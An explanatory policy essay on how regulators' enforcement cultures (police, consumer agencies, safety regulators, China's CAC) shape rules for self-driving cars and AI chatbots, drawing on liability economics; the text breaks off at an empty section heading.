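# How an agency's enforcement culture shapes the AI rules it writes

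## What enforcement culture is, and the three kinds of rule an agency can write

Enforcement culture is the habits and beliefs that people in a government agency share about what counts as a violation, how to find one and what to do about it. Scholars developed the idea by studying inspectors of strip mines, paper mills and farms, well before self-driving cars or chatbots needed regulation. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments have mostly left the regulation of AI to existing agencies. A police force or consumer protection office that takes on a new technology keeps its old purpose, its staff and its ways of dealing with people who break rules, and these may show in the rules it writes.

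### One crash, four questions

In a hypothetical case, a privately owned car is driving itself, empty, to collect its owner when it runs a red light and knocks down a cyclist, who breaks a leg. Police officers want to know who committed the violation. Staff at a consumer protection agency check whether the maker's advertisements misled buyers about what the car could do. Engineers at a vehicle safety regulator ask whether the product is defective, in which case every car of that model may do the same. Officials in an industry ministry ask how the crash will affect a sector that their government wants to grow.

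The answers can differ. Suppose low sun hid the signal from the car's cameras. That looks like a defect, but the maker's advertising may have been entirely honest, and the police officer still has no driver to charge. The remedies differ too. One agency would be satisfied with a penalty and another with a corrected advertisement, while the engineers would want every car on the road repaired.

In Denver in August 2026, a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo robotaxi that, by the company's account, was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the human for following too closely, as Metzger (2026) reported in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. When a driverless car is at fault, the officer has no driver to cite. Under a California rule that took effect on 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an alleged violation may issue a notice to the manufacturer instead.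 The manufacturer must pass the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked the incident for priority review as a danger to others, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The department, which oversees operating permits, then investigates, and it may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a manufacturer that cannot fix the problem, according to The Washington Times (2026).

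Two agencies sometimes handle the same event in parallel. On 26 July 2026, a car in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow line and hit a Waymo robotaxi. The city's police dealt with the crash, and Waymo also had to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, under a standing order on crash reporting (The Machine Record, *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, 2026).

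### Mission, culture, style and legal powers

The four agencies differ first in their institutional mission, which is the purpose they serve and the standard by which politicians and the public judge them. The police exist to keep public order, a consumer agency to ensure fair dealing, a safety regulator to ensure safety, and an industry ministry to promote growth. Officials seldom choose their mission. Howard-Grenville, Bertels and Boren (2015), in *What Regulators Need to Know About Organizational Culture*, list limited control over goals among the features that set regulators apart from other organisations. A legislature can even give one agency two conflicting purposes, as in a dual mandate, which is a legal duty both to promote an industry and to regulate it. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a dual mandate for nuclear power until Congress broke up the commission in the 1970s.

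An agency's culture comes from its daily work as much as from its stated purpose. Wilson (1989), drawing on studies of bureaucracies as different as the Forest Service and the CIA, argued that each agency builds its own culture from its critical tasks. Such a task might be the roadside stop for a traffic officer or the test report for a vehicle engineer. Howard-Grenville and her co-authors define organisational culture as members' beliefs and the actions that those beliefs guide and that in turn sustain them. They prefer "beliefs" to "values" because values predict action poorly. An agency's leaders may praise partnership with industry while its inspectors are quick to issue penalties, and the inspectors' behaviour is the better guide to what the agency will do. Regulators also tend to have strong professional subcultures, so an agency's lawyers and engineers may disagree about what counts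 as a violation.

Culture is a suspiciously convenient explanation, however. Howard-Grenville and colleagues concede that people often invoke it to "explain the unexplainable". *Regulatory Culture* (Meidinger, 1987) attributes the concept's rise partly to scholars' inability to make sense of large parts of regulatory activity without it. Because scholars adopted the concept partly to fill gaps left by other explanations, they need to tie it to something observable.

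Enforcement style is the observable side of enforcement culture. Grimmelikhuijsen, Aleksovska and colleagues (2024), in *Does enforcement style influence citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, divide it into formalism (how strictly or flexibly the agency applies its rules), coerciveness (whether it answers a violation with punishment or something milder) and accommodation (whether it considers the regulated party's point of view). In the example of the empty car at the red light, one agency imposes the standard penalty on the maker, whatever the sunlight conditions, while another meets the maker's engineers twice and settles for a software fix by the end of the month. Both responses count as enforcement, at least in the broad sense used by van der Heijden and Batura (2023) in *Enforcement concepts and styles*, which includes monitoring and corrective action.

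Researchers have named the recurring mixtures. Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, describe a legalistic style, which relies on strict application of the rules and on fines, and an accommodative style, which relies on advice and persuasion. Responsive enforcers cooperate with firms that cooperate and escalate against firms that do not. These categories are useful but rough. When the political scientists May and Winter looked for such types in the enforcement of Danish farm pollution rules, the styles they found did not fit the categories, and a continuum described them better.

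An agency's legal powers, meaning what the law permits or obliges it to do, are separate from its enforcement culture. In one case that Carrigan and Harrington review, American law set a penalty of $5,000 for an oil spill from a ship, but a 1987 analysis found that the Coast Guard typically fined much less and charged deliberate polluters two to four times as much as others. The fines therefore depended on the Coast Guard's judgement as well as the statute. Another case they review shows that a difference in enforcement style does not prove a difference in culture. Inspectors in the eastern region of the US Office of Surface Mining used legal sanctions more often than their colleagues in the west, but they faced small mining firms that often would not cooperate, while the western inspectors dealt with large corporations that employed environmental specialists.

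### Three kinds of rule

A behavioural mandate sets how a system, its maker or its operator must behave when the system is in use, and the authority enforces it after a breach. With a speed limit, for example, the police measure speeds on the road and fine drivers who exceed the limit, without reviewing their plans beforehand.

Under pre-approval, nobody may sell or use a product until an authority has examined and permitted it. For example, a drug company submits its trial results, the authority reviews them, and pharmacies cannot stock the drug until it is licensed.

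Incident investigation is a duty or power to find out why a failure happened, in order to prevent another rather than to punish. After an airliner crashes, investigators recover the flight recorders, reconstruct the flight and publish recommendations. The international rules for these investigations make prevention their sole objective and leave blame to others. Investigators depend on people admitting mistakes, so some organisations in fields such as energy and healthcare have tried to build what Howard-Grenville and her co-authors describe as a "just culture", in which staff can report errors without fear of punishment, but serious negligence and deliberate violations remain punishable.

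An investigation's purpose matters more here than its name. Police also investigate crashes, usually to establish who was responsible, which is part of enforcing a behavioural mandate. The order under which Waymo reported the Los Angeles crash is harder to classify, because NHTSA's engineers can use such reports either to learn why automated cars fail or to build a case against a maker.

Two other terms are easily confused with these. Self-certification resembles pre-approval, but no authority examines the product before sale. The maker declares that the product meets the standard, and the authority checks afterwards. American car makers sell new models this way, whereas in the European Union an approval authority must first approve the type of vehicle. A recall is a maker's duty to repair or withdraw a product found to be defective after sale. If the defect is in software, the maker may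 be able to send the repair to every car overnight. A car may need a recall even if no one has broken a traffic rule, for example because it brakes hard for shadows.

Real texts mix the kinds of rule, so each provision has to be classified separately. *道路交通安全法拟修订，自动驾驶汽车道路交通安全制度将写入法律* (吴, 2026) sets out the main provisions of China's draft revision of its Road Traffic Safety Law, which went to its first reading in August 2026. The draft requires pre-approval, since an automated car may use the road only after it has passed a test of whether it follows traffic rules and its owner has registered it. If the car commits a violation while its automated driving function is active, the maker or importer is responsible, and must prove any claim that the function was unrelated to the violation. This rule is a behavioural mandate, as is the ban on false or exaggerated advertising of the function. After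 a crash, traffic police may retrieve the car's data and collect evidence, a power that could serve an inquiry into causes but seems more like a tool for settling responsibility.

A rule's precision has little to do with which of the three kinds it is. A licence or a mandate can be worded broadly or specifically. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a broad requirement that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, be safe and secure with a specific one that names the protocol for testing them. Specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date sooner.

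### Levels of driving automation

Who can commit a driving offence depends on who is driving, so rules on automated cars use a scale of levels from SAE International, an engineering association that writes technical standards. At level 2 (L2), the human drives with assistance. At L3, the system drives but may ask the human to take over. At L4, the system needs no human within set conditions, such as a particular district or good weather. The empty car in the illustration is at L4.

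The legal break comes between L2 and L3. The Chinese draft defines an automated car as one that performs the entire driving task in the driver's place under the conditions its maker designed it for (刘, 2026, *为自动驾驶划定安全红线*). A car with only driver assistance, which performs part of the task, remains under the ordinary rules. Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, sees Beijing moving towards the SAE classification, with liability passing to the maker while an L3 system is engaged. L3 is the awkward level because a person is at the wheel and the system may have asked them to take over a few seconds before the crash.

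### Who writes rules

Legislatures pass statutes, but executive officials often write the text. Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving* (2026) reported that the Chinese draft came to the legislature from the cabinet and that the justice minister presented it. This doesn't establish which ministry wrote the first version, and without knowing that, it is hard to support a claim about how an agency's culture influenced the draft. Ministries also issue regulations and guidance under existing statutes, as do independent agencies, which work at some distance from ministers. Standards from bodies such as SAE are not binding until a lawmaker or regulator adopts them.

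"Rule" here therefore covers draft laws that an agency prepares, binding standards, orders and guidance. Drafts count because they show what an agency wanted before lawmakers started to bargain over it. Guidance counts because ignoring it can have consequences. California's notice procedure, for example, is set out in a short memo to the industry, and a manufacturer that misses the memo's deadline puts its permit at risk.

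### The claim to be tested

The claim is that an agency's mission influences, but does not determine, its choice among behavioural mandates, pre-approval and incident investigation. Carrigan and Harrington point out that legislation defines a regulator's mission and narrows its options but still leaves it substantial discretion, and the claim concerns only that discretion. A police force without the power to issue permits will not write a permit scheme, whatever its culture. The informative cases are those in which an agency could have written another kind of rule.

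Such cases are hard to find because a single text can combine several missions. The Chinese draft is a traffic safety law, yet its stated approach is to balance road safety with the growth of the automated-driving industry, according to 法治日报's *道路交通安全法修订草案提请审议* (2026). The claim would be weaker if police, consumer agencies, safety regulators and industry ministries with similar powers wrote much the same rules for the same car. It would also be weaker if agencies that share a mission wrote very different rules because of their legal powers or the firms they regulate, as may have happened among the mine inspectors.

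## Reading an agency's enforcement culture before it writes a rule

A forecaster can avoid circular reasoning about an agency's culture by describing the agency from older material, dating the description, and writing down what rule it implies before reading the draft. Otherwise, it is easy to see a licence scheme, conclude that the agency is cautious, and then use its caution to explain the licence scheme. This kind of explanation fits any rule, so it cannot predict one. If the draft is already public, the forecaster can choose an earlier cut-off date and ignore everything after it, though that takes discipline.

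Older material from outside AI is the most useful for judging an agency's enforcement culture. An agency's last AI rule usually predicts its next one well, but perhaps only because officials copy their own text. If the agency treated video platforms or ride-hailing firms the same way years earlier, habit becomes a more likely explanation.

The forecaster should predict how the rule will define the problem, whom it will bind, what evidence it will require, and when the agency will step in. Calling an agency "tough" or "cooperative" predicts very little, since almost any draft contains something of both. A forecast that the rule will bind app stores, or will require test results before launch, can be proved wrong by the text of the rule.

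### Five places to look

Five sources are usually enough to forecast an agency's rule: its founding statute, the sanctions it uses most, the professions of its staff, the kind of case they handle every day, and the failure others would blame them for. To see how each one affects the text of a rule, suppose that a food safety inspectorate has to write one for chatbots that tell restaurant customers which dishes contain nuts.

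The founding statute is the first thing to read because it limits what the agency can do. The relevant parts are the purpose clause, the list of parties the agency has power over, and its powers to test, license or punish. If the inspectorate has power only over food businesses, its rule will bind the restaurant but not the company that built the chatbot. The purpose clause also limits which of the chatbot's mistakes the rule can address. A wrong answer about nuts concerns the inspectorate because someone may eat the dish, but a rude answer does not.

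The sanctions an agency has actually imposed over the past few years are a better guide than the statutory maximum, as the Coast Guard's modest fines for oil spills showed. An agency that mostly fines has to prove a breach by a particular party, so it has reason to write precise duties and make firms keep records. One that mostly suspends products has reason to require registration or permits, which it can then suspend. One that mostly warns and advises can work with a vaguer duty, because the inspector will explain it on the visit. The food inspectors in the example usually issue a notice with a deadline, and their chatbot rule will probably give restaurants the same chance to fix problems before any penalty. Published figures can mislead because agencies tend to announce fines but not warnings or advice given by phone.

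Staff ask for the kind of evidence they were trained to read. Lawyers want records that would stand up in a hearing, and engineers want test results. An agency's job advertisements and annual reports often show its mix of professions. Food hygiene officers learn to list each step at which food can become dangerous and to document the control at that step. They will probably ask the restaurant for a written analysis of how the chatbot could give a wrong answer, along with a log of its answers. They are unlikely to ask for the model's error rate on a benchmark, because nobody in the office would know how to interpret it.

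The routine case matters because officials fit a new product to something they already handle. The inspectors' routine case is a kitchen visit, so they see the chatbot as one more place in a restaurant where allergen information can go wrong, like a mislabeled tub. This view leaves out the possibility that one faulty model gives the same wrong answer in four thousand restaurants, which no kitchen visit would reveal.

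Blame mostly affects when an agency acts. A regulator can fail by letting something harmful through or by holding something useful back, and outsiders rarely blame it equally for both. If a customer dies after a wrong answer, newspapers will ask why the inspectorate let restaurants use the chatbot at all, but hardly anyone will notice if a good chatbot reaches restaurants a year late. The inspectorate therefore has a reason to act early, while an agency whose minister judges it by new investment has a reason to wait.

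The sources can conflict. In the example, the habit of kitchen visits suggests that the inspectorate will check chatbots after they are in use, while its fear of blame suggests that it will check them beforehand. It does not have the staff to examine every chatbot, so the most likely compromise is a rule that makes each restaurant test its chatbot's answers before use and keep the results for the next visit. A forecaster who cannot resolve the conflict should write down both predictions, with rough odds for each.

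### What enforcement research measured

The links in the example are inferred from what each habit would make convenient. There is a lot of research behind them, but most of it is about something slightly different.

Much of the work on enforcement culture starts from the question of why people obey rules. The deterrence approach assumes that they fear punishment, so the regulator should make detection more likely or penalties larger. The compliance approach assumes that many violators do not know the rule, do not understand it or cannot afford to follow it, so the regulator should explain and assist. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) combined the two in the best-known version of the responsive style. Textbooks often draw this as a pyramid, with advice at the base and loss of the licence at the tip. Punishing everyone first would cost too much and antagonise firms willing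 to comply, while never punishing would invite abuse.

Van der Heijden and Batura find no firm evidence that responsive regulation always delivers what it promises, but the theory is still useful for forecasting a rule's penalty clauses. An agency that wants to escalate penalties needs a rule that includes each step (a warning, a deadline, a suspension, a revocation). A draft with one heavy penalty doesn't allow that.

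The three dimensions of enforcement style (formalism, coerciveness and accommodation) came out of this literature, and scholars still disagree about the list. Some add education or technical assistance as a further dimension. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues do not, because advice and fines are alternative responses to the same violation, so both belong on the scale of coerciveness. In a draft rule, formalism would probably show in how few exceptions the rule allows, coerciveness in its penalties, and accommodation in a firm's right to be heard before a decision.

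The same team used the dimensions in a survey experiment with 5,765 people in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and Norway. The samples were representative, and the team registered its hypotheses in advance. The researchers varied the enforcement style of a regulator in food safety, financial security or data protection, and measured people's trust in it. They expected a strict, punitive and unaccommodating regulator to win more trust, because criminologists had found that the public thinks judges are too lenient. Enforcement style had no overall effect on trust, though strictness and punitiveness each raised it slightly. Accommodation made no discernible difference, and the effects varied between countries and fields. The experiment gives little support to officials who believe that the public wants harsh rules, though that belief may still lead an agency to write one.

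None of this research measured how agencies draft rules. Studies of enforcement style mostly looked at inspectors and the firms they visit, and the experiment's participants were citizens. Predicting an agency's rules from its enforcement style is therefore an inference. It is reasonable where drafters want rules their own inspectors can use, but weaker where lawyers in a distant policy department write the rules or other ministries rewrite them.

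Reputation theory comes closer to rule-writing, because it deals with what agencies try to do and why politicians let them. The theory comes mainly from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, and *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power* (Bertelli and Busuioc, 2020) sets out his argument in order to criticise it. Agencies depend on the good opinion of several audiences, such as politicians, professional bodies, industry and the press. With enough support, an agency gains authority that its statute never gave it. Carpenter's example is the US Post Office in the early twentieth century, which had supporters in both parties and could start programmes that elected politicians had not imagined and did not at first welcome. Politicians defer in such cases because they would otherwise lose the recognised benefits of the agency's competence, or because its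 allies would make resistance politically damaging.

This changes how a forecaster should use two of the five sources. An agency may write rules that go beyond its statute, and the blame that matters most comes from the audience whose support the agency needs. Bertelli and Busuioc object that this kind of authority lets officials escape democratic control, and that audiences may credit an agency with expertise it does not have. A forecaster should heed the second point, since public praise is poor evidence of what the staff can do. The theory also developed around elected governments, and in a one-party state the audience that matters most may be the leadership.

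### Three Chinese approaches to algorithms

Several Chinese bodies took up much the same technology at once. *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (Sheehan, 2022) compared three of them at the turn of 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, had published thirty draft rules for recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what a video app or news feed displays next. The draft told companies to spread "positive energy" and required them to explain algorithms that had infringed on users' rights.

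The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a white paper on "trustworthy AI" with a research lab at the online retailer JD. The term means systems that are robust, unbiased and explainable. In November 2021 CAICT issued its first certificates, for facial recognition systems. The Ministry of Science and Technology left companies to supervise themselves. It published guidelines asking universities, laboratories and companies to set up their own ethics review committees, and its expert committee followed with a set of ethical norms.

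Each body produced what its ordinary work would suggest, but their differing powers and enforcement capacity may also explain the results. CAICT cannot issue binding rules, so tests and certificates were almost all it could offer. The science ministry is better evidence because it did write formal policy. In March 2022 the Party's Central Committee and the cabinet issued a text on technology ethics that grew out of the ministry's draft and also relied on internal committees. But the ministry mainly handles research and has less practice than CAC in policing companies, so its lighter approach may partly reflect what it was able to enforce.

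### Fixing the reading of CAC in January 2022

Sheehan's article appeared on 4 January 2022, days after CAC issued the final version of its recommendation rules. That date is a convenient cut-off for asking what someone using the five sources could have written about CAC's next rules.

CAC's place in the Chinese system matters more than any statute. It also serves as the office of a Party commission on cyberspace, which Xi Jinping used to chair. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes controlling online content as CAC's main purpose. That paper is imperfect evidence because Sheehan wrote it after two further CAC rules, but the 2022 article had already described CAC's approach as the most rule-based of the three and the one most concerned with how AI spreads information.

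CAC's usual enforcement case involved a platform on which unacceptable content circulated. The recommendation rules go back to 2017, when the Party turned against the news and media apps of ByteDance, later famous for TikTok, because algorithms rather than editors chose what users saw. The Party feared losing its power to set the agenda of public discussion, and CAC would take the blame if that happened again. CAC showed in July 2021 that it would cut off a product's distribution, when it ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi while it investigated the company's handling of data.

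The professions of its staff are harder to establish from outside. In January 2022 Sheehan expected CAC to depend on CAICT for the tools to check whether an algorithm was explainable. Later, when CAC officials first met companies about their algorithm filings, they reportedly understood little of the technical detail, and company representatives had to resort to metaphors. That fits the reading, but it came too late for a forecaster working from the cut-off to use.

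In 2018, CAC and the police ministry issued a regulation, not specific to AI, on online services with "public opinion properties or social mobilisation capabilities", roughly those that could sway or organise large numbers of people. A provider had to assess its own security before launching such a service, after a major change in technology, or when its user numbers grew significantly. The recommendation rules later used the same phrase to define which companies had to use the algorithm registry they created.

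From this record, a forecaster could have expected CAC's next rules to treat AI as a source of dangerous content and to bind the company that offers the service to the public. The forecaster could also have expected CAC to want a filing and a self-assessment from that company at launch, or earlier if possible, and to leave the technical tests to someone else.

### What CAC wrote next

Developers file information with the registry on how they trained an algorithm, including the datasets, and how they use it. They also complete a security self-assessment report. CAC then publishes a limited version of the filing. Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app, one for each algorithm.

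In November 2022 a CAC regulation extended the registry to "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for artificially generated images, video, voice and text, and required labels on content that might mislead the public. Five days later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and officials soon decided that rules written with deepfakes in mind were inadequate for chatbots.

The CAC's April 2023 draft on generative AI required both training data and output to be "true and accurate", which no developer of language models knew how to guarantee. Seven departments signed the final version, released in July, which Sheehan calls significantly less restrictive. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) explains that under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm. It also reports that on 31 July, two weeks before the measures took effect, a leading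 app store said it was removing nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT because they lacked the necessary permits.

The measures told companies to uphold "Core Socialist Values" but gave no way to measure whether a model did. Several months later TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee that works under CAC, set out exactly how to test training data and output for illegal content (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*). The tests came from a technical body, as the reading suggested, but one close to CAC rather than the industry ministry's think tank.

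The measures on human-like AI are the hardest test. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to sustain an emotional relationship with the user, such as a virtual girlfriend. CAC and four other bodies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider must submit a safety assessment to the provincial cyberspace office before launch, after a major change in technology, and on reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that the provider has done so before listing its app. The triggers closely follow those of the 2018 regulation, but use specific user numbers instead of referring only to significant growth.

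| Part of the rule | What the record suggested in January 2022 | Generative AI measures (2023) | Human-like AI measures (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Content that could sway public opinion | Illegal or politically unacceptable output | Emotional dependence and self-harm, as well as banned content |
| Who is bound | The company offering the service to the public | The same | The same, and app stores |
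| Evidence | A filing and a self-assessment | A filing and a security assessment, with tests set by TC260 | An assessment report covering training data, time spent by users, their ages and responses to crises |
| Timing | At or before launch | Before launch | Before launch and again as the service grows |

The 2022 reading did not predict how the measures define the problem, because nothing in it pointed to loneliness. The measures forbid providers to cater excessively to users or to induce dependence, regardless of what the chatbot says about politics. China had long restricted minors' use of video games, and Singer and Sheehan see the measures as the first application of that anti-addiction toolkit to AI. A forecaster who looked only at CAC's record on content would probably not have predicted these rules.

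The form of the rule was much more predictable than its subject. CAC set out to regulate attachment but asked for much the same kind of paperwork as before, which limits how well the rule serves its new purpose. The safety assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules* (2026). It covers dependence indirectly, through figures such as how long people use the service.

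The sanctions also follow the older pattern. The largest fine, 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000), would not trouble a company like ByteDance, but suspension would. ByteDance's Doubao, with about 345 million monthly users, and Alibaba's Qwen, with about 166 million, shut down their user-built characters around the day the measures took effect. Tencent's Yuanbao had already done so on 30 June. Smaller apps kept running, which suggests that the threat of suspension matters most to companies with a very large service to lose.

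### Draft and final text

CAC's drafts seem to ask more of companies than its final rules do. The draft on human-like AI, which CAC published alone in December 2025, required separate consent before a company could train models on users' conversations. It also required a human to take over when a user expressed suicidal intent, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). The final text requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information, and in a crisis the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or an emergency contact. It also exempts customer service, work assistants and other tools that do not involve sustained emotional interaction.

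Singer and Sheehan predicted much of this in February 2026, while the draft was still under revision. They called the training-data clause a prime candidate for softening and thought CAC was unlikely to impose such demands on every chatbot. They reasoned that officials had spent three years streamlining compliance to avoid harming Chinese AI companies, and that an outright burden on all of them would go against that effort. This reasoning had little to do with CAC's culture.

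The generative AI rules had followed the same course in 2023, when CAC alone issued a strict draft and several agencies signed a softer final text. Sheehan describes this as CAC's usual method: it writes the draft, often with experts from other ministries' think tanks, and brings the ministries in as co-signatories at the end. After ChatGPT appeared, China's leaders apparently also gave the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, the job of coordinating AI policy. A forecaster might therefore use CAC's enforcement culture to predict the draft, then expect pressure from elsewhere to lighten the burden on companies. This pattern rests on only two cases, and the softening did not extend to children. The draft of the later rules would have let minors use companionship services with a guardian's consent, but the final text bans virtual partners and relatives for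 minors.

### When the remit widens

An assessment of an agency's enforcement culture goes out of date. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026), CAC concentrated on what it calls content security for most of the past five years, but over roughly the last two it has also taken up psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. Sheehan warns that China's internal politics are hard to read from outside and that parts of his account are informed speculation. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likewise finds that earlier Chinese rules concentrated on content safety, algorithms and data protection and offered little on agents or human-like AI.

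The widening is clearest in the work of TC260, which now has a separate working group on AI safety. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out in September under CAC's guidance. Its preface warns of automated cyberattacks, of digital risks spreading into the physical world, and of AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control. The framework has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. It also names promoting AI innovation as the first priority, which one would not expect from the 2022 reading of a content regulator.

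The roles of the other two bodies have changed as well. The science ministry had promoted ethics review as self-supervision, but in the spring of 2026 ten departments issued binding procedures for it, with the industry ministry leading the drafting. At about the same time, the industry ministry published a system of standards for humanoid robots and CAC released a draft on digital humans, according to 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*. The industry ministry still favours standards, much as its think tank did in 2021. But a forecaster who associated ethics review with the science ministry would have expected the wrong ministry to write the rules, and studying an agency's habits cannot predict a government reorganisation. In 2022 Sheehan thought automated vehicles might give the industry ministry an opening, and they later did.

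The framework is not binding, but Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators could still use it as a yardstick for companies (央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). It may also help forecasters, because its list of risks is public and comes out before the draft rules. The previous version, from September 2025, listed addiction to human-like AI products, and CAC published its draft on the subject about three months later. The new version lists the risks of agents and of robots separately for the first time. Most of the risks in these frameworks have not led to a rule so quickly, and some may never do so.

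## Choosing between behavioural mandates, pre-approval and incident investigation

An agency that keeps writing licence schemes may be acting from habit, or it may regulate products that need licences. To tell which, a forecaster needs some idea of what rule would suit the product regardless of which agency wrote it. Economists and legal scholars have worked on that problem for decades, mostly by comparing control before harm with control after it. Their results don't settle every case, but they provide a baseline. The further a rule departs from that baseline, the more plausible it is that the agency's mission explains the rule.

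### What a behavioural mandate needs

A behavioural mandate works only if the authority can observe the conduct and punish somebody for it. A camera can record a driverless car running a red light, and a law can make the manufacturer answerable. A mandate is much harder to apply to a companion chatbot that slowly makes a user dependent on it, because no single message is a violation and at least three parties shaped the conversation: the developer that trained the model, the company that built the app and the user who wrote the character.

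Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that courts can handle such cases by tracing people's decisions through each stage of a system's life, from choosing its training goal to monitoring it after release. Each party's share of the liability would depend on how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. Hilbert concedes that it is still hard to divide liability when many parties built one system, or to prove fault when the model is opaque. A regulator can avoid part of this difficulty by naming the responsible party in advance, as CAC did when it named the company that offers a chatbot to the public.

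A mandate that the authority enforces only after an accident works much like legal liability, the duty to compensate people one has harmed. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) named four things that decide whether liability is enough: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. A large robotaxi company does well on ability to pay and on the chance of a suit, since the victim can identify the car and its owner. A ten-person company whose model helps someone make a poison does badly on both. It is what economists call judgment-proof: the harm could far exceed everything it owns, so the threat of damages barely affects its behaviour.

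Larger penalties can make up for missed violations if the firm can pay them. By Shavell's (2008) reasoning in *Liability for Accidents*, if only one injurer in four has to pay, damages must be four times the harm to preserve the incentive to take care. A mandate is therefore weak, however strict its wording, if the agency sets a low maximum fine and has few inspectors.

Investigating only after harm occurs also saves money. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, imagines restaurants that can install sprinklers for $2,000. The sprinklers cut the long-run chance of a fire from 4% to 1%, and a fire does $100,000 of harm, so they prevent $3,000 of expected harm. If checking for sprinklers costs $500, a regulator that inspects every restaurant spends $500 on each. A court that checks only after a fire spends an average of $5 per restaurant,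 because only 1% have fires. Owners still install the sprinklers, because without them they would expect to pay $4,000 in damages.

Inspecting everyone stops being worthwhile once a check costs more than $1,000, while a court inquiry stays worthwhile up to $100,000, so courts can afford to examine behaviour in far more detail than inspectors. The example assumes that owners can pay and that the court can establish the cause of the fire. Because those assumptions often fail, Shavell recommends using regulation as well as liability, and *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) also found that using both is generally best. Police who measure speeds on the road give up some of the saving from investigating only after a crash in order to catch speeding drivers who haven't crashed yet.

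### What pre-approval needs

Pre-approval needs control of the point at which a product enters the market, and a test that predicts how the product will behave in use. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, attributes the power of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to the rule that a company cannot market a drug without the agency's approval. AI has no comparable point of control. Some companies build systems only for their own use and others adapt a model they bought, so it is unclear when a system enters the market or which company should apply. Cars are easier to control because an authority can refuse to register them. Phone apps can be controlled through the app stores, as CAC has done.

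Pre-approval testing is harder to apply to AI than to drugs, because a car maker can change its driving software overnight, while a tablet on sale is chemically the same as the one in the trial. Testing also works best on a product with a narrow task. The AI devices the FDA has authorised mostly use fixed algorithms, and none was generative as of April 2026, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

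An authority also has to decide which products to examine, and a convenient measure for choosing them can become outdated. Early rules for frontier AI selected models by the amount of computation used to train them. The AI Now Institute objected that the American threshold, 10²⁶ operations, exempted every system then in use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also uses training computation as its example of a proxy that can fail. It instead defines frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. But it acknowledges that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area despite scoring poorly overall.

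### When results are hard to measure

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, compare rules that prescribe equipment or procedures, rules that set a result and leave the method to the firm, and rules that require firms to plan. Setting a result works if the government can measure it cheaply. Prescribing equipment works if firms do much the same thing with stable technology. If measurement is expensive and firms differ or change quickly, the best remaining option is usually to make each firm analyse its own risks, which it knows better than the government does.

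Meat inspection shows how this works. American inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, which does not reveal microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture made each plant write a step-by-step analysis, like those food hygiene officers learn to do, with a limit for every point where contamination could occur. A plant does not need approval for its plan, but the plant violates the rule if the plan proves inadequate or if the plant ships contaminated food.

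If a regulator only requires a plan, a firm can write a good one and ignore it when it becomes expensive. A Massachusetts law required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to follow the plan. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms will probably not carry out costly plans unless the regulator can make them take the public's goals seriously.

Frontier AI seems to fit the case for planning rules. The technology changes within months, and nobody can count the disasters a model might help cause. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles and close oversight, then moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves. They assume that regulators can judge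 whether a company's practices are adequate more easily than they can write detailed rules. If that is wrong, they say, a more rule-based approach may be better.

A planning duty is a behavioural mandate on the company's staff. It becomes pre-approval if the company cannot release its AI system until an official accepts the plan.

### What incident investigation needs

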